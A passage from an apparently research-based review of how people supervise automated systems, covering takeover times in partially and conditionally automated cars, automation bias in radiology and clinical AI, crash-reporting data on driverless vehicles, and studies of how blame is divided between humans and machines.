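These figures measure how consistent each effect was, not how large. A tau of −0.90 means that performance after a failure nearly always got worse as automation increased, but the decline could have been slight or disastrous. The second row is also based on six experiments at most.

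That row compares automation on either side of the boundary between the second and third stages of the four-stage model. The researchers' explanation is that people who still choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared when the machine stops. For medicine, this suggests that a failure would do more harm in a program that recommends a dose than in one that displays a risk score, even if a clinician has the final say over both. The boundary is less useful for comparing driving levels, because every feature from Level 1 up steers or controls speed.

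Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professionals. Eight licensed crews worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, using computerized procedures at four degrees of automation, starting with manual operation. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close off the line with another valve. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance or change their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved, the opposite of what the effect predicts.

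Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the valve broke while the procedure software, whose automation the experiment varied, kept working. They saw no reason why good software should make a crew worse at handling a broken valve. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were, not what the readings showed. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and nobody had measured routine performance for comparison. The operators reported more "out of the loop" problems as automation increased.

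Jamieson and Skraaning answered the complaint about numbers by adding two scenarios from the same series of experiments, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They would not give operators' impressions more weight than measured performance. Another critic agreed that the stuck valve was a realistic failure but doubted that it would surprise anyone after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that some crews never worked out how to deal with it.

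For questions of blame, the objection about the valve matters most. When the valve stuck, the procedure software could not go on to its next step, so the crew had a sign that something was wrong. A Level 2 car that misses a stopped vehicle may keep driving without giving the driver such a sign. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that automation need not make a trained crew less alert, but it doesn't show how well the same crew would catch a software mistake that gave no sign.

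Other evidence from demanding workplaces favours automation. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports an experiment in a complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Before their nuclear study, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that laboratory results are a poor basis for predicting performance in complex systems, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

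Drivers are more like the students in the meta-analysis than like a nuclear crew. They usually have little training in the automation, no written procedure to follow and no colleagues watching the same displays. It is therefore reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect in cars until someone shows otherwise, but there is less reason to assume it for an experienced surgical team.

### Supervising at Level 2

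*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that drivers can watch the road and still fail to respond to an obstacle in their path. On a test track, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably for about half an hour, then failed to react to a stationary object ahead. Twenty-one drivers hit the object, though they generally had their eyes on it. Many of those who crashed had expected the car to avoid it.

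A camera that checks where drivers are looking would have classed most of these people as attentive. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes. Both sides in a dispute about fault could cite these figures. A manufacturer could argue that a careful driver would have avoided the object, as 55 drivers did. A safety engineer could reply that an arrangement in which 28% of supervisors fail is a bad way to prevent crashes.

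The evidence is less clear on how much partial automation draws drivers' attention away from the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some experiments found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not. Some also found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

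The way a car shares the steering can affect how well people supervise it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a virtual-reality simulator. Their car travelled along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. In every automated run, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, to simulate a failure to detect the motorcycle. Only the driver could prevent a collision, and only by steering, because the pedals did nothing.

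Half of these runs used shared control, in which the driver and the car steered together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. The other half used traded control, in which the car steered until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. Drivers reacted faster under shared control and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist. The researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time but not the wider safety margin.

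After each run the drivers rated how much control they felt they had. Slower drivers tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. Perhaps people who felt confident saw no need to hurry. The participants were few, young and mostly from one university's community, and George and colleagues regard the results as preliminary evidence for their method. If the pattern holds up, a driver's sincere statement that they were in control would be weak evidence that they were.

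This is a problem for meaningful human control, whose tracing condition requires someone who understands what the system can do. A questionnaire can show that drivers feel in control or responsible, but not that they understand the system. The ratings were more useful for guiding design. The more the driver and the car pulled the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also complained about cars that resisted their steering, and liked subtle guidance that matched what they were trying to do. At the same SAE level, a car that makes intervention easy makes the driver's job more achievable.

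### Taking over at Level 3

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 takeover experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, on automation at Level 2 and above. People took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimated what affected takeover time by comparing conditions within the same experiment.

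| Comparison | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Request to take over instead of no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

People take over more slowly when the warning is longer because they use the time they have. In the slowest case, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do it quickly. If a driver took eight seconds after a long warning, an investigator can't conclude from this that the driver was careless or was incapable of taking over in four.

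The effect of handheld devices is more troubling for Level 3, since a driver who is allowed to look away may well pick up a phone. The few experiments in which drivers had their eyes closed found a similar delay, of about 1.2 seconds. In a handful of experiments, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request to take over used a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. The manufacturer chooses that signal, so a slow takeover is not always caused by the driver.

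Takeover time also doesn't show whether the takeover worked. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the time until the driver's first conscious input. Researchers typically record that input when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than a tenth of the way. After that, the driver still has to avoid whatever prompted the takeover request.

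Many experiments give drivers seven seconds of warning. Liang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, citing an early experiment in which drivers had a poor grasp of the traffic around them after that much warning. The recommendations they collected range from 5 to 15 seconds. One group judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

Average takeover times can make seven seconds seem more adequate than it is. In one of the experiments Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers in dense traffic at 120 km/h took an average of 3.52 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would take nearly 5.9 seconds, leaving about 1.1 seconds, or 38 metres of road, to brake or change lanes. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about the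 2019 meta-analysis, noting that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a slow average tended to have a wide spread, so the gap between the slowest drivers and the average tends to be larger in situations that slow everyone down.

Drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but worsen when the warning is unnecessarily long. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. A single warning time set by statute could not adapt to the driver like this. In the experiments used to estimate the buffer, the recommended warning exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds.

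Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. If those drivers were mainly company test drivers who were watching for problems, their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would respond.

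### Checking a machine's medical advice

Clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even though they rarely have to respond within seconds. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a grade supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had set the grades themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

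| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the software's suggestion was wrong. A hospital would count on these radiologists to catch such mistakes. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images without a suggestion, so the bad advice may not account for the whole gap.

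For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased version favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

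The researchers also showed some clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though the highlighted areas had little to do with the disease and should have exposed the bias. The drop was slightly smaller than without the highlighting, but the difference could have been chance. Explanations of this kind therefore do not necessarily enable doctors to spot a bad recommendation.

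Other design changes have helped more. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with AI results that the researchers had falsified in 12 cases. When the AI result wrongly indicated that nothing was abnormal, the radiologists missed 33.0% of abnormalities, compared with 2.7% without AI. When the software also outlined the areas it flagged as suspicious, they missed 20.7%. This comparison rests on only four X-rays, and the radiologists still missed far more with the improved version than without AI.

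In the same experiment, when the software wrongly reported an abnormality, the radiologists agreed 86.0% of the time if they believed that its result would stay on file, and 80.5% of the time if they believed that it would not. One plausible reason is that disagreeing with the software feels riskier when a lawyer might later read its result. If so, keeping the records an investigator needs could slightly weaken the independent judgement that makes a human check worthwhile.

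Language models can automate all four stages of a task at once, and *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) calls it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to them. Most of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students, so the paper is wrong to argue that researchers established the effect only in trained operators. However, the experiments on older automation did not test anything like a general-purpose chatbot.

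In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training clearly did not fully protect them from the bad advice, but how much it helped is unknown because there was no untrained group for comparison.

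### Rare failures, long exposure and real stakes

Machines fail much more often in experiments than in ordinary use, because researchers would need enormous numbers of participants to observe a few failures if they were as rare as in a good commercial product. The mammography suggestions were wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, and the virtual car headed for a motorcyclist in every automated run. Such frequent mistakes may make people suspicious, in which case experiments underestimate how far someone will trust a machine that has been right for a year. Practice also makes people quicker, as the one-second gain at the second takeover shows, but an owner who has to take over twice a year gets very little of it.

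Experiments are also short. George and colleagues' participants drove for about 14 minutes in total, not counting practice. Over several months, a driver might learn that the car handles a particular junction badly and watch more closely there, or might gradually stop watching at all. Most experiments can't reveal either habit, because the session ends too soon and participants have no way to learn the schedule of failures.

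Mistakes in a driving simulator or on an old X-ray harm no one. Real danger might make people more careful, or it might make them panic. Image-reading experiments can also leave out colleagues, the patient's earlier scans and the chance to order another test, any of which might catch a mistake. On the other hand, participants know they are being watched. George and colleagues also told theirs that the car might detect objects incorrectly and that they would have to intervene, so the drivers who were slow to save the motorcyclist had good reason to expect trouble.

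## What field data show about systems in use

Crash reports and hospital records show how automated systems perform outside the laboratory, but they were not designed to test whether a level of automation matches what people and machines do.

Level 2 systems are now far more common than Level 3. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, describes Level 3 vehicles as "very rare". China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (郑, 2026) reports July figures from the ministry showing that 70.5% of new cars in China in 2026 had Level 2 systems and 34.2% could follow a route through city streets with a driver supervising. The Level 2 label therefore covers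 millions of drivers with very different supervising tasks, from watching a car hold its lane on a motorway to watching it turn across traffic.

### Counting crashes by level

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. A crash can qualify if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA chose this window to allow for handovers and for drivers confused about which mode the car is in. The current rules took effect in June 2025 and treat Level 2 systems and automated driving systems (ADS, Levels 3 to 5) differently.

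| What happened | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly report |

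NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies will file about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports and 5,425 ADS crash reports a year. Nearly half of the ADS reports concern minor crashes that Level 2 manufacturers don't have to report, and without them the ADS figure falls to 2,810. The higher ADS total therefore doesn't show that ADS vehicles are more dangerous.

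Even that comparison lacks the number of miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 ADS incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but estimates that the vehicles' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.5 incidents per million miles. Part of the fall may come from the narrower reporting rules of June 2025, and the mileage is interpolated from the few totals that companies have announced. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage because it uses the order as an early warning of defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates.

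Level 2 counts can also miss crashes that the manufacturer never hears about. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some cannot send crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Tesla reported 207 Level 2 crashes in May 2026, its highest monthly total, according to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles. The figure could reflect more driving with the system on, worse performance or both, and Tesla redacts most of the details. Even where data links are good, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, as a letter about Tesla's data from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out.

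The reported automation level can also be wrong. NHTSA says companies have reported Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2. Police records look no more reliable. *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (Somvanshi, Tusti and colleagues, 2025) counts 3,345 crash cases at Level 1, 1,148 at Level 2 and 156 at Levels 3 to 5 in Texas in 2024. The last number looks suspiciously high. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of federal reports from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, found 736 public-road crashes with Level 4 automation on, of which at most 104 could have been in Texas. The Texas data may include vehicles whose automation was off, or officers may have entered the wrong level.

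Companies differ in how they record an empty driver's seat. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi fleet, enters "none" as the operator of its driverless cars. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, listed a remote operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that selecting the "none" entries for 2021 to 2024 produced 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. A researcher who assumed that these entries covered all driverless crashes would mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

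### Partial automation and attention

IIHS (2024) and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little sign in crash records and insurance data that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

The clearest evidence on partial automation came from BMW and Nissan cars. BMWs with partial automation did not crash significantly less often than those with only a feature that helps prevent lane drifting. Nissans with partial automation did crash less often on motorways and similar roads than those with simpler safety features. But they also crashed less often on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or below, where drivers would seldom have switched the system on, so something else, such as who bought the better-equipped cars, may explain the difference. These studies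 compare cars by their equipment, so they cannot show how risky it is to drive with the system on.

Drivers' attention also changes as they get used to the automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. By the end of the month, those whose car could centre itself in the lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking their hands off the wheel or using a phone. The trial was small and measured attention, not crashes.

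The driver's job on SAE's scale is the same in the fourth week as in the first. The trial suggests that drivers do it less well as they come to trust the system, so a brief test with new users could lead a manufacturer to overestimate how well drivers will supervise the car. This also matters when assigning blame, because a manufacturer that can foresee the decline has a reason to design against it.

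Some drivers deliberately defeat the safeguards. Weighted rings sold in China imitate a hand on the steering wheel, so a car's log could record a driver holding the wheel when nobody was. An investigator could not rely on such a log to establish what the driver had been doing.

### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo is the only US company that regularly publishes enough driverless mileage to calculate a crash rate. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), comes from the company's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

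Teoh and his co-authors have submitted an independent comparison to a journal. Companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or possibly yes for only 159 of the 736 Level 4 crashes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

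Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was slightly higher than the human rate, but that result is based on two crashes. The comparison excludes motorways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

Waymo publishes its own running comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. For crashes that injure someone, the two analyses give nearly the same percentage but different underlying rates.

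| Analysis | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate for human drivers is two and a half times as high partly because the company adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they could be made in many ways. Teoh and colleagues made different choices and got nearly the same percentage, which is reassuring.

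Injury figures also understate the severity of driverless-car crashes, because the car may have nobody in it to hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the car was empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between ADS and human crashes. Towing figures, by contrast, overstate severity. Only the ADS vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159, although the ADS vehicle was usually the one that was struck. Jang attributes this to operators collecting a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

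Teoh and colleagues judged the Level 4 vehicle to be the likely or possible main contributor in 23 of the 159 more serious crashes. In Jang's study of rear-end collisions that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles ran into someone else about once for every eight times someone ran into them. Human drivers as a group do each equally often. The other driver was probably at fault in most of these crashes, so establishing that the system was driving is not enough to assign responsibility.

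However, companies write the descriptions on which many of these judgements depend. Jang used a language model to sort the reports and told it to rely only on where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes the recorded damage indicated that the ADS vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the company's wording. Human readers might be harder to mislead, but they depend on the same descriptions, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies had fully redacted some of them.

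None of these rates applies to Level 4 vehicles in general. Cruise's vehicles were also Level 4, but 35% of their reported crashes were serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can say whether its cars crashed more often. A hospital or city choosing a Level 4 shuttle from a new company would learn very little about the shuttle's safety from Waymo's record.

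### The people behind a Level 4 car

A driverless car can still get help from a person in an office. The federal crash form puts remote driving and remote assistance under one heading, although the difference can determine a car's level of automation. Waymo's entries have "none" under that heading, even though the company uses remote assistants.

About 70 of Waymo's assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo (2026). The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so there is about one hour of staff time for every 340 miles. One person could not supervise 43 cars the way a Level 2 driver supervises one, so the figures are consistent with Waymo's description of staff who answer questions when a car's software is uncertain. The figures don't show how often the software sends questions or how often the answers prevent a crash.

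Waymo told Congress that its staff have never driven a robotaxi remotely on US roads. However, Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a traffic lane, though the company said this had happened only in training.

Senator Markey's staff questioned Waymo, Tesla and five other companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to say how often remote staff step in. Tesla said its staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Whether that makes the car Level 3 depends on whether it ever needs the remote driver's help to stop safely. Outsiders cannot tell without the information the companies withheld.

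The report also describes working conditions that the levels of automation don't cover. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence instead of an American one. Messages between a car and overseas staff take about 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe when staff only give advice.

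Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. Markey is a critic of the industry, and the tone of his report reflects that, but its staffing and delay figures come from the companies.

### Medical devices in the clinic

Medical reviews count devices because the FDA publishes which ones it has cleared but not how often hospitals use them. Among 49 machine-learning devices approved by February 2020, Lyell and colleagues classed 23 as assistive, 12 as providing autonomous information and 14 as making autonomous decisions. Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023 and placed 86% at Level 1, 6% at Level 3 and the rest at Level 2.

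These counts are a poor guide to what patients encounter. A Level 1 robot that surgeons use every day counts the same as a Level 3 robot that hardly any hospital has bought. Both teams also worked largely from written product descriptions, which describe the clinician's intended role rather than how busy clinicians behave.

Records show that clinicians often reject software warnings. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined 157,483 warnings shown to clinicians as they prescribed drugs, and found that 52.6% were overridden. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate, but the proportion ranged from 92% for warnings about allergies to 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. An override is therefore weak evidence of carelessness until someone checks what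 the warning was about and how often such warnings are wrong.

The pattern is similar for a newer machine-learning tool. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, followed a sepsis alert in five hospitals for two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, so they were not accepting every alert. But the software missed 18% of the sepsis cases, so clinicians had no alert to evaluate for those patients.

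Clinicians have less opportunity to check the software during a colonoscopy. The software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. The doctor decides whether each box contains a polyp, so the software is assistive. If both the software and the doctor miss a polyp as the camera passes, the doctor has no box to review and usually doesn't get a second look.

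Relying on this help may also weaken the doctor's own skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for some patients. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

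The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tired or hurried doctors may account for part of it, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. If the effect is real, a hospital that buys assistive software may be weakening the skills of the doctors who are supposed to catch its mistakes. A doctor who misses an adenoma on a day when the software is unavailable would have the same formal duty as before, but a somewhat worse chance of fulfilling it because the hospital bought the software.

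## Surveys and mock-jury studies of who gets blamed

Surveys suggest that many owners of Level 2 cars misjudge which driving tasks are still theirs, so a driver can neglect a task without knowing they were responsible for it. In other studies, researchers give ordinary people a short invented case, called a vignette, and ask who is to blame. The answers can change a lot even when the level of automation stays the same.

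### What users think is left to them

The name of a Level 2 system affects what people think they can safely do while using it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about five such systems, in which the interviewers gave only the systems' names. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while no more than 33% thought so for any other system. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

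The survey measured what people infer from the names, which may differ from what Tesla owners believe about their cars. Names can also make people too cautious. General Motors designed Super Cruise, one of the five systems, for hands-free driving, yet at most a third of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it.

*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems, including how many said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

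| System | Designed for hands-free use? | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | Yes | 53% |
| Autopilot (Tesla) | No | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) | No | 12% |

IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed to these differences. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, while the word "Assist" suggests that the driver is still in charge. The owners also differed in age and sex, so the systems may not explain the whole gap. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) also found that all three groups said they were more likely to do other things, such as eat or text, when the system was on.

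"Comfortable" is ambiguous here. Some of these drivers may have believed the car didn't need watching, while others may have known it did and felt comfortable not watching it. A driver who knowingly neglects the road deserves more blame than one who trusted a misleading commercial, but the figures don't show how many drivers were in each group.

Even drivers who know the general rule may not know what the car is doing at a given moment. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz and said whether its speed control and lane centring were active. Half had received a short introduction to the dashboard symbols. Most volunteers, trained or not, struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect. Most of the untrained volunteers also had trouble noticing that lane centring was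 inactive, while many of the trained ones noticed but could not explain why it was inactive.

A larger survey found that owners often misunderstood how their own car shares the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports answers from 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla vehicles. Most believed that their system kept helping when they steered slightly to one side of the lane. The Ford and Nissan systems did, but the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped centring the car.

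The system's design still affected what owners said they would do. IIHS showed them a video in which their car approached a pickup truck towing a trailer that weaved in and out of its lane. Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 48% less likely than General Motors and Tesla owners to say they would stay hands-free. Mueller attributes this to drivers hesitating to steer if they have to switch the system on again afterwards. If that is right, a manufacturer can change how well its customers supervise the system without changing what they believe about the car.

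Public understanding of full automation seems to be improving. Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports a 2026 survey by J.D. Power, a market research company, in which 58% of Americans correctly defined it, up from 43% two years earlier. But people can understand full automation and still misjudge what their own cars can do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026) outlines a new survey on both subjects, due to finish in mid-2027.

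Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for an AI system's mistakes. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The survey measured opinions about liability, not whether radiologists know which parts of a reading the software leaves to them, which would be more comparable to the driver surveys.

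### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, either a human or a machine drove while the other monitored and was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake. The cases with a machine driving resembled Autopilot, and those with a human driving resembled Guardian, a Toyota system that can override the driver.

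When the driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on the monitor, whether it was a human or a machine. In other cases both made a mistake, because the driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing. Participants in all five studies then blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the difference varied widely.

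| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 recruited online | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 recruited online | 17.5 |
| 3, choice between killing one person or five | 389 recruited online | 3.6 |
| 4, case presented as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5, repeat of study 4 | 2,000, representative of the US population | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will tend to excuse manufacturers when both driver and car fail, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. The direction of the effect is well supported, but a difference of 2.6 points in the most representative sample is weak evidence for a large bias in court.

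The effect on the machine's blame was clearer. In the second study, a machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian received 75.6 points, while one that made the same mistake under a human monitor received 59.5. Having a second culprit doesn't seem to explain all of this drop. In the first study, machines that shared control with another machine received 68 points, while those that behaved identically but shared control with a human received 57.2 when driving and 53.4 when monitoring. People seem to excuse a machine partly because a human was there, which is the pattern Elish described as a moral crumple zone.

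In the same data, participants gave drivers and monitors similar amounts of blame when both had failed. This result may matter more to anyone who hopes to infer blame from a level of automation. The largest difference was about 7 points, in the second study. In the national sample, the difference was 1.4 points and could have been chance. SAE's levels depend heavily on who is driving and who is only watching, but participants cared more about whether the driver or monitor was human.

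Participants rated either the car or the company that made it, and blamed the two about equally. Those who blamed the car may have wanted someone at the company to be punished, or they may have meant only that the car caused the death, as a storm might.

Awad and colleagues expected similar patterns outside driving, including among doctors. In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes their explanation that people believe the human operator controls how the technology is used, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". Whether the shift is undue depends on how much control the physician had. A doctor who can check a recommendation against the patient's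 scan has much more control than one who can only accept or ignore it.

### Jurors and a chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested a worry among legal scholars that doctors might refuse good but unusual advice from an AI system for fear of being sued, since malpractice law favours standard care. The scenario in their March 2020 experiment involved a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient.

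Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion carries great weight, so the researchers recruited physicians there as well as members of the public.

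| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
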